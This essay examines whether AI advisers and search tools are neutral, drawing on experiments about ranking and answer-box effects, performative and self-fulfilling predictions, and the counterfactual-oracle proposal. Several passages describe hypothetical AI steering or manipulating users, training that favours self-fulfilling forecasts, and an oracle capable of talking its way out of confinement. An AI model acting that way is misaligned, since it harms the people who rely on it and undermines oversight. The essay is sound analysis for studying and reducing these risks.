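Some critics of Karnofsky doubted that people would be content with tools for long. Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that requiring a person to approve every step slows the whole process. If people take up a share h of the total time, faster software can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For instance, if human approval accounts for half the delay in an automated trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. As the software improves, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the gain from removing the person grows.

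People may also become the weaker partner. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

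The technical reason is that an AI able to act can learn more. It can decide which data to collect and which experiment to run next, whereas a pure tool has only the data people give it. An agent can also choose to only communicate, so with enough experience to know when acting doesn't help, it should answer questions at least as well as a tool. Yudkowsky also questioned Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without first suggesting the change to the driver.

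These arguments have held up fairly well as predictions, at least in that AI companies now sell agents alongside their chatbots. But they are about what people will build, and they don't settle whether a system that never acts can steer people, so someone could accept them completely and still believe that a tool is neutral until it becomes an agent.

### The user asks and the user decides

Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps produces information for him "to consider, use and export or discard as I wish". In this version of the claim, the user decides what to do with the output, which is a real protection. A system that answers only when asked cannot set the agenda on its own, and the user can change the settings, ask for another route, or close the program. If a board copies a chatbot's verdict into a notice without reading it, it seems reasonable to say that the board, rather than the chatbot,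 has failed the members.

But the freedom to reject an answer mainly protects people from bad answers. A member of the cooperative who checks every claim will find no mistake in either the reply favoring repair or the reply favoring selling, so she can't decide which to reject by checking alone. She decides freely, but her decision may still depend on which reply she received.

Her own aims can help her decide when checking the reply does not. If she already knows that she wants to keep her home almost no matter what, she can reject the reply that favours selling, even if it is accurate. The user-decides version of the claim is therefore most convincing for people who have settled aims and ask how to achieve them, and weaker for people who ask because they don't know what to aim for.

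Earlier answers also influence some of the questions users ask. If the first reply recommends repair and suggests getting quotes, the board will probably ask about contractors next, and then about loans. Although the board chooses each question itself, after an hour it may know a lot about roofs but nothing about what buyers are paying. An adviser with plans could steer people this way on purpose, as Bostrom feared, but a series of ordinary, helpful replies can have the same effect.

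People can also lose some of their freedom to refuse a tool's advice as they use it more. Gwern observes that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them, and that people who only supervise a machine lose the skill they would need to correct it. The dependence in Armstrong's list might develop this way. For example, the cooperative might stop paying for an annual survey because the chatbot seems to answer questions about the building well enough. It could still reject the chatbot's advice, but it would no longer have anything to compare the advice with.

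Yudkowsky conceded in his reply that he had tried to describe precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and had not got far. Experiments can answer part of this question. The most useful design would give participants every freedom Karnofsky describes, letting them reword the question, ask for alternatives and ignore the result, and would vary only which defensible answer came first. The user-decides version predicts that the groups will make much the same choices. Comparing people who had already made up their minds with people who had not would show for whom this is true. An experiment in which participants read one fixed reply and then choose would be weaker, because a defender of the objection could say that real users push back.

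### An accurate answer still has to select

The accuracy version agrees with common sense. A doctor who tells a smoker the risks of smoking does not manipulate him, even if he quits the same day. True and relevant facts help people act on their own reasons, and objecting to learning them seems like objecting to knowledge itself. For many questions, the accuracy version is right. When only one answer fits the evidence, such as the year a building was built or which of two routes is an hour shorter, an accurate answer leaves no room for steering in the sense used here.

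Most advice leaves more room for choice, because each statement must be accurate, but the adviser must also decide which statements to make. Suppose ten true facts bear on the cooperative's decision and a readable reply has space for four. The adviser could choose those four in 210 ways, before considering their order or wording. Some of those selections would be silly, but many would be fair.

Even with more computing power, a system would have to select what to tell the user. Yudkowsky pointed out that the full explanation of a chess computer's recommended move is a search tree of billions of possible sequences. Nobody can read that, so the summary, the second of Karnofsky's two steps, has to leave out almost everything. Gwern relays Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit a downside that matters to people, or may describe a suggestion as attractively as possible. A system with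 hidden aims could do either deliberately, and a system without them could still omit a downside because it ranked too low to fit in the summary.

Choosing whichever facts most improve the user's understanding, as a defender might suggest, requires a judgment about how much each consequence matters. Yudkowsky's own translation of the tool proposal was close to this suggestion, with a program that would try to bring the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences closer to reality. Suppose a member underestimates the monthly charges after a repair by 30 and rents elsewhere by 40, and the reply has room to correct only one of these errors. If both sums matter equally, the reply should correct the larger error, about rents, which makes her more inclined to repair. If charges matter twice as much to her, because she is certain to pay them and may never rent, the error about charges counts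 as 60 against 40. With the same facts and the same aim of accuracy, the reply should then correct that error instead, which makes her more inclined to sell.

In principle, the user could supply these weights. A pensioner might tell the chatbot that she cannot risk a higher bill, and a good reply would take that into account. But many people ask before they have worked out what matters most to them, and two hundred households receiving the same notice do not share a single set of weights.

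To test the accuracy version, researchers would need replies in which independent reviewers, preferably from both sides of the question, had confirmed every statement. If readers of different accurate replies reached the same decision, the selection of facts would not matter much in practice. If they decided differently, the researchers could then show everyone the full list of facts. If the difference disappeared, that would suggest that omissions had caused it, while any remaining difference would suggest that the first reply had also changed how people weighed the facts.

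### When people consult other sources

In the many-sources version of the claim, a reply can tip a decision, but this does not matter much because people also argue with relatives, read the news and get second opinions, and a slant in one source may cancel an opposite slant in another. This is a claim about the size of an effect, so no conceptual argument can refute it. Such an argument can at most show what would have to be true for the effect to stay small.

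One condition is that the sources make different mistakes. Suppose a member averages n estimates of the repair bill and gives each the same weight. If k of them are too high by the same amount b and the rest are correct, her average is too high by

k × b / n.

If she averages figures from five people and one overstates the cost by 10,000, her estimate is off by 2,000. If four of the five got that same wrong figure from one chatbot, her estimate is off by 8,000. Asking a second chatbot may not help if both learned from similar text. In the experiment on metaphors for time, models from several companies all produced one of the same two metaphors, which is a small sign of this problem.

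The condition also fails if people don't look for other sources. Someone who enjoys research may ask a chatbot and then read three reports, but someone with a job and two children may ask it because she has no time to read them. A good answering system saves its users the work of comparing sources, so the better it seems to work, the less reason they have to compare them.

Small effects can also matter when a decision is close. Suppose 200 members would have voted 103 to 97 to repair a building rather than sell it, but a slanted notice changes the minds of four who favored repair. The result becomes 99 to 101. A researcher measuring the effect on individuals would find a shift of only two percentage points, but the building would be sold. In a vote of 150 to 50, the same shift would not change the outcome. Whether the many-sources version is right may therefore depend on the decision as much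 as on the adviser.

Defenders of the claim that these systems are neutral need evidence from ordinary life. Records of what people do after getting an answer would show how often they consult another source. Experiments in which participants could search freely would show whether the effect of a first answer fades once they have seen others. Researchers would also have to compare the answers of different systems, because consulting several is only a safeguard if their answers differ. Predictions are a special case because a forecast that many people act on can help bring about the predicted outcome, and a second source may then appear to confirm the forecast.

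### When the system declines to answer

A question-answering system, or oracle, can influence people through its choice of which questions to leave open. Answering fewer questions may therefore not make it neutral, even though silence seems to leave people where they were. For example, a government might ask an oracle which of several energy technologies will work, and fund the ones that receive a clear yes. By answering "undetermined" to every question about solar power, the oracle could hold solar research back for years without making a false prediction about it.

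The oracle in that example has a plan, but a system without one can have the same effect by answering some questions and not others. Suppose a chatbot gives a verdict only when it is at least 90% confident and otherwise replies that it can't say. The cooperative asks whether the repairs are likely to stay within budget and whether the buyer is likely to complete the purchase. The chatbot answers the first question because thousands of renovations are on record, but declines to answer the second because it has seen few sales of entire cooperatives. Cautious members will probably prefer the option they have been told something about. With a threshold of 70%, the chatbot might have told them that the buyer would very likely complete the purchase, and selling would have looked as safe as repairing. Both thresholds are reasonable, and the company may have chosen one without considering its effect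 on housing decisions.

A chatbot's refusal to answer also helps determine what people do next. If it will not discuss the sale, the board may phone the estate agent who hopes to arrange it, or put off the question until the condition of the roof forces a decision. Which happens depends on who else is available to ask.

If nobody could know whether the buyer will complete the purchase, "undetermined" is the only honest answer. By the definition used here, that answer steers nobody, even if it makes the members nervous about selling. The difficult cases are those in which a careful adviser could either give a qualified answer or decline. Researchers can study them by comparing people who receive the qualified answer, people whose adviser declines, and people who never had an adviser to ask. If declining were neutral, the last two groups would make the same choices.

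## Search rankings and single answers, 2013 to 2026

A search engine can influence people without making an argument, because the order of its results affects which pages they read. In 2013 the advertising company Chitika analysed about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result received 32.5% of them and the second 17.6%, while only 8.5% went to results beyond the first page. People may have clicked the top results because those were the best pages, so measuring the effect of position itself requires an experiment that changes the order and keeps the pages the same.

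*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments, with 4,556 undecided voters, that tested whether biased search rankings could shift voting preferences. Epstein has since argued that technology companies threaten democracy, and he reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his written testimony to the US Senate. The experiments can be judged separately from his advocacy.

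### The order of the results

In four of the experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main rivals in Australia's 2010 election, about whom they knew almost nothing. They read short biographies, said how they would vote, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone got the same 30 real results, six to a page, and could open any of them. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first and those that favoured Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

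The largest of these experiments had 2,100 participants, 700 in each group. Before searching, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two slanted groups chose the candidate their ranking would favour. Afterwards, 961 did. Epstein and Robertson call the increase "vote manipulation power":

(961 − 701) / 701 = 37.1%.

The 37.1% is a percentage of the candidate's original supporters; as a share of all 1,400 people, the increase is 18.6 percentage points. Steering, as defined earlier, compares the two orders. Gillard received 489 of 700 votes under the order that favoured her and 228 of 700 under the order that favoured Abbott, a difference of 37.3 percentage points. This figure is close to the 37.1% only because the voters began almost evenly split.

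Few people noticed the slant in the rankings. In the first experiment, 75% of those who saw a slanted order showed no sign of awareness. The researchers then hid the slant by moving one result for the other candidate into third place, and nobody in a group of 102 people detected it. In the large experiment, which used the same method, 8.6% did. More people probably noticed than these figures show, as Epstein and Robertson concede, because they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people.

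People who noticed the slant in the search rankings moved further towards the favoured candidate (45.0%) than those who did not (36.3%). Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust a search engine's ranking so much that they take a visible slant as confirmation. But people who read more of the slanted pages would have had more chances to notice the slant and to be convinced, so noticing it may have had no effect.

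Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, replicated the shift with 3,600 people in 39 countries. The results count against the no-goals version of the neutral-tool objection, since a list of links has no goals and still changed votes. They also weaken the user-decides version, because everyone was free to open the lower results. They are weaker evidence about accurate answers, because the list put nearly every page for one candidate ahead of every page for the other, and a well-informed reviewer would be unlikely to accept that ranking.

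### One answer instead of a list

In 2014 Google began showing a box with a single answer above some of its results. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested such boxes with the same two Australian candidates. In one experiment with 177 people, the search results alternated evenly between the candidates, but some participants also saw a box stating that one of them "is the better candidate". The number who chose that candidate rose by 38.6%. Their ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not shift significantly in the same direction. Perhaps people followed the box's suggestion because they had to choose and had little other information.

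When the results already favoured the same candidate, adding the box made no significant difference to votes (48.7% with it and 44.1% without). But people with the box opened fewer pages, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25 for people without it.

A third experiment removed the list altogether. Its 1,138 participants picked questions about two other Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, and heard replies from an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. More answers with the same slant produced a larger shift, but also made the slant easier to notice:

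| Questions asked | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Share who reported a slant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 40.7% |

When one of the six answers favoured the opponent, only 7.1% reported a slant, and the increase was still 50.0%.

People who noticed the slant were sometimes less affected by it here. Among those who asked four questions, the increase was 21.7% for people who reported a slant and 75.0% for people who did not. With six questions, the two groups hardly differed. Epstein and colleagues think that years of finding correct facts at the top of search results have taught people to trust a ranking in a way they do not trust a lone answer.

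The spoken answers also differ from the cooperative's two accurate replies. The assistant answered one question by saying that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Participants in the other group heard the same sentences with the names swapped. The two versions cannot both be true, so the experiment measures how far people follow an answer they cannot check. It does not test the accuracy version of the objection.

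### Laboratory voters and a real campaign

All these participants used one rigged source for a few minutes and then voted in an election that did not affect them. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged in 2015 that real voters know the candidates and hear from their campaigns, which might reduce or cancel the effect.

They responded with a fifth experiment, during India's 2014 national election. They recruited 2,150 undecided people who had not yet voted and showed them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. Participants rated their familiarity with the three men between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. The number who chose the favoured candidate rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6%, or 3.6 percentage points as a share of all participants. Of the participants, 99.5% showed no awareness of the slant.

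This is what the many-sources version would lead one to expect, a much smaller effect among people who know more, though the country, the candidates and the number of choices had changed too. Epstein and Robertson answer that a small effect can still decide a close election. For a race between two candidates, they estimate the largest winning margin that rankings could overturn as

W = i × u × VMP,

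where i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those who are undecided, and VMP is the vote manipulation power. With 80% online, 10% of them undecided and a power of 25%, W is 2% of the vote. With the 10.6% measured in India, it is about 0.8%. The formula also assumes that every undecided voter online sees the slanted ranking.

They argue that a power of at least 20% should be easy to reach in real elections. As evidence, they note that the Indian figure rises to 19.8% after removing 56 people whose preferences moved away from the favoured candidate. But some people change their minds for unrelated reasons, so removing only those who moved away from that candidate would inflate the estimate even if the rankings had no effect.

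These experiments also don't show that the shift lasts, since participants stated their preferences immediately after searching. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that it may fade, but expect repeated exposure to strengthen it. Epstein's group later studied repeated exposure in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* and exposure on several platforms in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*. Both papers concern content that leans the same way each time, whereas defenders of the many-sources version have in mind a voter who hears from opposing sides.

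### Measuring how far a platform can move its users

Votes in a mock election are hard to compare with what people do on a working platform. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure that applies to any service whose operator can change its output. Performative power is the largest average change in users' behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its system:

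P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of users, and F is the set of changes the firm could make. For each user u, z(u) is what the user does now and z_f(u) is what the user would do after change f. The function dist measures how much the two differ, E is the average over chance, and "sup" means taking the change with the largest effect.

Suppose 100 people search for advice about an old building, and a researcher records whether each one opens a renovation guide. If swapping the top two results would change this for 15 people, and no other available change would affect more, performative power is 0.15. It would still be 0.15 if eight switched to the guide and seven switched away from it. Steering requires movement in one direction, but performative power counts movement in every direction. A high value therefore shows that a firm could change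 what people do, but not that it favours a side.

Researchers do not need to know the firm's intentions, prices or competitors. They also do not need to test every possible change, because the effect of any single change is a lower bound on the total.

Hardt and colleagues use the measure to separate two ways in which a firm can improve its predictions. It can learn from existing data how people behave, or it can steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that

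loss after learning ≤ lowest possible loss + 4LP,

where L limits how sharply the prediction error can change when behaviour changes. If P is close to zero, steering gains the firm almost nothing. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power and personalisation increases it, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. This supports the many-sources version in part, but only where people actually switch between services that differ.

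For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension to measure this power on real searches. Volunteers searched as usual while the extension randomly rearranged some of their results in the background, imitating an update to the search algorithm. Comparing clicks under different arrangements separates the effect of a page's position from the effect of its quality, which was not possible with Chitika's figures. The experiment also partly answers the objection to laboratory studies, because the volunteers were looking for things they wanted to find. However, it measures only where they clicked, not whether they believed what they read.

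### Searching from what one already believes

Users can also narrow the answers they get through the words they type. After the US election of November 2020, people in states with a higher Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won" (a correlation of 0.53). Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined this habit in 21 studies with 9,906 people in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

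They first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and for a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way. The lean correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). In another study, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had meant to confirm what they believed.

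The researchers then had people google randomly assigned terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Across the six topics, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. People who saw identical results under differently worded searches ended up with similar beliefs, so the pages caused the difference. Answers from ChatGPT-3.5, a model long since replaced, produced a difference of about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though they acknowledged the opposing view.

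Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands google either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then pick an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who read about risks. Caffeine has both benefits and risks, so two largely accurate selections of pages can probably lead people to different choices. This is evidence against the accuracy version, although nobody checked every page the students read.

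Outside the laboratory, people choose their own search terms and so steer themselves to some extent, as a defender of the user-decides version could point out. But in a study of 751 people, most of the persistence of old beliefs had little to do with the wording of the search. About half searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words, and their prior beliefs strongly predicted their later ones (a coefficient of 0.64). The other half all used the balanced term "caffeine health benefits and risks", and their coefficient was only slightly lower, at 0.55.

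Asking users to correct the problem themselves had limited success. A second search did not help in a small study of 130 people. When participants considered beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs, the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups fell from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the chatbot's instructions shifted users' beliefs without any effort from them. In an experiment, 793 people each typed a question about how age affects mental abilities, and a chatbot answered in about 250 words. One version gave the most relevant answer and the other covered several perspectives. People who received the broad answer held a more favourable view of ageing minds, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40 for the other group, and found the reply just as useful and relevant. Users in both groups wrote their own questions, so the difference came from the chatbot's instructions.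 Leung and Urminsky treat larger changes in belief as an improvement, but they did not test whether the broad answer left people closer to the truth. They also expect less benefit on topics where people resist changing their minds, or where a broader search would bring in falsehoods.

The narrow search effect can occur without sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A system that neutrally picks the most relevant pages for "caffeine health risks" will return pages about risks.

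### Summaries above the search results

Answer boxes were taking clicks from websites before language models wrote them. In a 2017 study that Epstein and colleagues cite, 12.3% of 112 million queries produced an answer box, and the box reduced clicks on the first result from 26.0% to 19.6%. They also quote estimates that the share of searches ending without a click rose from 43.9% in 2016 to 64.8% in 2020.

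Google introduced AI-written summaries to its American users in 2024. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 58% of them made at least one search that produced a summary, and summaries appeared in 18% of all searches in the study. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

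Pew did not assign the summaries at random. Google showed them more often for long queries and full questions, so the kind of search may explain some of the difference in clicks. A page view also does not prove that someone read the summary. Still, a reader could discover what a summary left out by opening the cited sources, and almost nobody in the sample opened them.

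## Predictions that change what they predict, 2017 to 2026

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour. People hear that the bank can't pay its depositors and rush to withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of it out and can't get it back in time, so the rumour comes true. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it.

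Computer forecasts can change the chance of the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on this effect, called performative prediction. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank may charge him more interest, which can make him default. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will die, doctors who believe it may stop trying to save her. Other forecasts can make the predicted outcome less likely. When a model flags a discharged patient as likely to return to hospital, staff may follow up with him and prevent his return.

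People rarely investigate a forecast that came true. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that self-fulfilling forecasts are troubling even apart from the harm they do, because their success hides mistakes in how people made and used them. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withdraw treatment, her death counts as a correct prediction, and nobody learns whether she would have lived with treatment. Some forecasts come true only in the records. If software predicts more crime in a district and police send extra officers there, they will probably record more crimes even if residents commit no more than before.

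### Two correct forecasts for one cooperative

Suppose the housing cooperative asks a chatbot how likely the cooperative is to collapse financially within two years, and every member reads the answer. If the chatbot answers 50% or less, few members leave and the true chance of collapse is 20%. If it answers more than 50%, many leave, the rest cannot keep up payments on the shared loan, and the true chance is 95%.

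Write f(p) for the true chance of collapse after the chatbot announces p. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct once people have heard it and reacted to it:

f(p) = p.

Both 20% and 95% pass this test. A forecast of 60% fails, because announcing it raises the chance to 95%.

Economists studied this equation long before anyone applied it to AI. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public forecasts of social events were impossible, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions. For a single probability, the true chance cannot be below 0 when the forecast is 0, or above 1 when the forecast is 1, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal for some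 forecast.

Sudden reactions can break this guarantee. Suppose instead that a forecast above 50% would frighten the members into raising money, which would cut the chance of collapse to 20%. After any other forecast, they would do nothing and the chance would be 80%. Every forecast would then be wrong once the members read it.

Heitzig thinks the more common difficulty is that several forecasts are self-consistent. In his example, a startup founder asks an AI system how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if the system reported it. The evidence about the company does not determine which one the system should report.

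This case challenges the claim that accurate answers only inform people. The two replies about repairing or selling the building included different facts, so a defender of that claim could ask for a more complete answer. Here the evidence is the same and either forecast would be exactly right once members read it, but the chance of collapse is 75 percentage points higher if they read 95% than if they read 20%. If both forecasts are equally defensible, choosing between them steers the group.

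A defender of the accuracy version can still reasonably reply that the chatbot should not have given a single number. It could have told the members that the chance is about 20% if most of them stay and 95% if many leave. A well-informed reviewer would probably prefer that answer, which also shows the members that the outcome depends on them. But it requires information about how they will react, and many systems, such as credit scoring systems, are designed to give one figure.

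### Why scoring for accuracy can favour collapse

Suppose the chatbot's developers score each forecast by its squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the cooperative collapses and 0 if it survives. When the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how far the forecast p is from the true chance q. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is. A forecaster normally has no control over that uncertainty, so the best policy is to report p = q. But when the forecast affects q, the forecaster can also reduce the error by making the outcome easier to predict.

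| Announced chance of collapse | True chance after members react | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

A system that picked the forecast with the smallest expected error would announce 95%, and the cooperative would almost certainly collapse. Even the badly mistaken forecast of 60% scores nearly as well as the correct forecast of 20%. The same rule can also lead to survival. If the two possible chances of collapse were 5% and 80%, the system would announce 5%, and the cooperative would probably survive.

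Another standard scoring rule would not solve the problem. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get their highest expected score only by reporting honestly, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all such rules give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme.

The best-scoring forecast can even be false. Suppose the members react gradually, and the true chance of collapse is 10% plus half the announced chance. The only self-consistent forecast is 20%, with an expected squared error of 0.16. If the system announces 0%, the true chance falls to 10% and the expected error to 0.10. Scoring for accuracy would then reward the system for wrongly telling the members they face no risk. Hudson points out that the forecasts with the best scores are typically not self-consistent, which makes them much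 less useful for decisions.

Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem its general form in 2020. They defined the performative risk of a model as

PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases after people react to a model with those settings. The function ℓ gives the error on a case z, and E is the average. Ordinary training assumes D stays the same whatever the model predicts.

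Repeated retraining may not lead developers to the model with the lowest performative risk. In the example with gradual reactions, announcing 0% gives the lowest risk. If the developers start there and keep correcting the forecast to match what happened last time, it moves to 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on toward 20%. At 20%, the forecast matches the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

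### Whether ordinary training would do this

Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) brought this worry to a wider audience in AI safety. Its characters argue about whether a machine trained only to make accurate predictions could end up manipulating the people who consult it.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a prediction machine would seek self-fulfilling forecasts by default, and offered money for a convincing counterargument. He expected such a machine to represent itself, if at all, as one more object in the world, so nothing in particular would lead it to look for forecasts that come true when announced. Critics in the discussion replied that training keeps whatever reduces error, so if a model's forecasts affect the data that developers score it on, training will favor a model that happens to make self-fulfilling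 forecasts. One critic agreed, however, that a model trained on data it could not affect, and then left unchanged, probably would not behave this way.

The details of training matter here. Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the settings in whichever direction reduces the error. Ordinary training treats the recorded outcome as a constant. In the example with gradual reactions, the error then falls as the forecast p approaches the true chance q, and the adjustments stop when they are equal, at 20%. If the calculation also included the effect of the forecast on the members, the expected error would be

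0.10 + 0.3p,

and training would push p all the way down to 0. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, conclude that training which ignores this effect leads to self-consistent forecasts. A "stop gradient" is the instruction that makes the software treat a quantity as constant.

Ordinary training therefore does not push the chatbot towards collapse in the original example, where the members react at a threshold. But what happens to the cooperative depends on where the forecast happens to start. Repeated training on the outcomes will bring a forecast that starts at 40% down to 20%, and one that starts at 60% up to 95%.

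Hudson lists four ways in which a system might nevertheless come to favour more predictable outcomes:

- The model might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets might select among whole models by their accuracy.
- A model trained only on historical data might carry its habit of seeking accuracy into a setting where it can influence events.
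- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

Selection among models requires the least sophistication. Suppose a firm sells two forecasting programs to similar cooperatives, one that settles on 20% and one that settles on 95%. If the firm keeps the program with the smaller errors after a few years, it will usually keep the one used by the cooperatives that collapsed, even though neither program compares outcomes or represents what a collapse is.

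Users can cause a similar drift by repeating a question. In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell describes operators who repeatedly ask a predictor the same question while it receives news of its earlier answers. The answers change until one stays correct after people have heard it. Demski gave a more personal example in the discussion of Maxwell's first post. Someone often does what the machine predicts, which makes his behaviour more regular and the next prediction easier, though neither he nor the machine is trying to produce this result.

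These arguments support part of the objection that AI systems are neutral tools because they have no goals, since a model trained once on old data has no incentive to make the world more predictable. But when each of several forecasts would prove accurate if people heard it and reacted, a starting value or a customer's choice between two programs can still determine which one they hear.

### When people think an AI has predicted them

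A prediction can affect people who never see it. Naito and Shirado tested this in four studies with 1,305 participants (*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, 2026). They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who treats her choice as a sign of what the AI predicted may expect $3 if she takes only Box B and $1 if she takes both. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning and still disagree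 about whether it is rational.

In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random device. Some participants in the AI groups first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, but this had no significant effect beyond that of the words "AI system" alone.

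Across both studies, the AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). This choice always costs $1, which is a quarter of the $4 available if Box B is full and all the money available if it is empty. The researchers estimate that average earnings fell by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicted.

The AI did not predict anything. In the first study, the researchers programmed it to give everyone the same output. Nobody told participants how accurate it was, but before seeing the result they guessed that it would match their choice about 62% of the time.

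Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy, 62%, does not fully explain what they did. If the AI is right with probability a whichever choice a person makes, then under evidential reasoning the expected payoff is $3a for taking only Box B and $(4 − 3a) for taking both. Taking only Box B is therefore better when a is above two thirds, and 62% is below that threshold. Some participants must have given estimates above the average, but those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their actual choice to the choice they expect to make. They found no sign that ignorance of AI was responsible, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B.

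The third study used everyday stories. In one, a job applicant has finished her interviews at one company when another invites her to interview. The first company makes offers only to candidates its AI predicts will not interview elsewhere, and it has already decided, so refusing the second interview cannot help her. Across three such stories, participants gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of choices after an AI prediction and 10.6% with no prediction. A human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect, at 36.6%, so the effect is not unique to AI. The decisions were imagined, and people might act differently with a real job at stake.

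In the last study, 201 people made the box choice five times and learned the AI's prediction after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest, that they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

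Much of the increase has a more ordinary explanation. Accuracy rose significantly only in the group for whom the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. In that group Box B was empty every time, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to switch. The share who took only Box B stayed about the same in the group for whom the AI always predicted that choice. The increase is therefore not enough to conclude that arbitrary predictions came true. More surprisingly, 30.6% of the group who kept finding Box B empty still took it alone in the final round, twice the share who did so with a random device in the second study.

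These experiments show that a system can change what people choose even if it has no goals and no working prediction method. They are weaker evidence about steering as defined here, because they mainly compare an AI with a random device rather than one defensible answer with another. An experiment in which an adviser tells people what they are likely to do next would be a closer test.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

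Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive to influence events. They assumed the worst case, an oracle AI so capable that it could talk its way out of confinement if this would earn it more reward. In their design, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If people do get to read the answer, the oracle receives no reward. The rule is

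R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns rewards only when its answer cannot affect anyone, so its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle.

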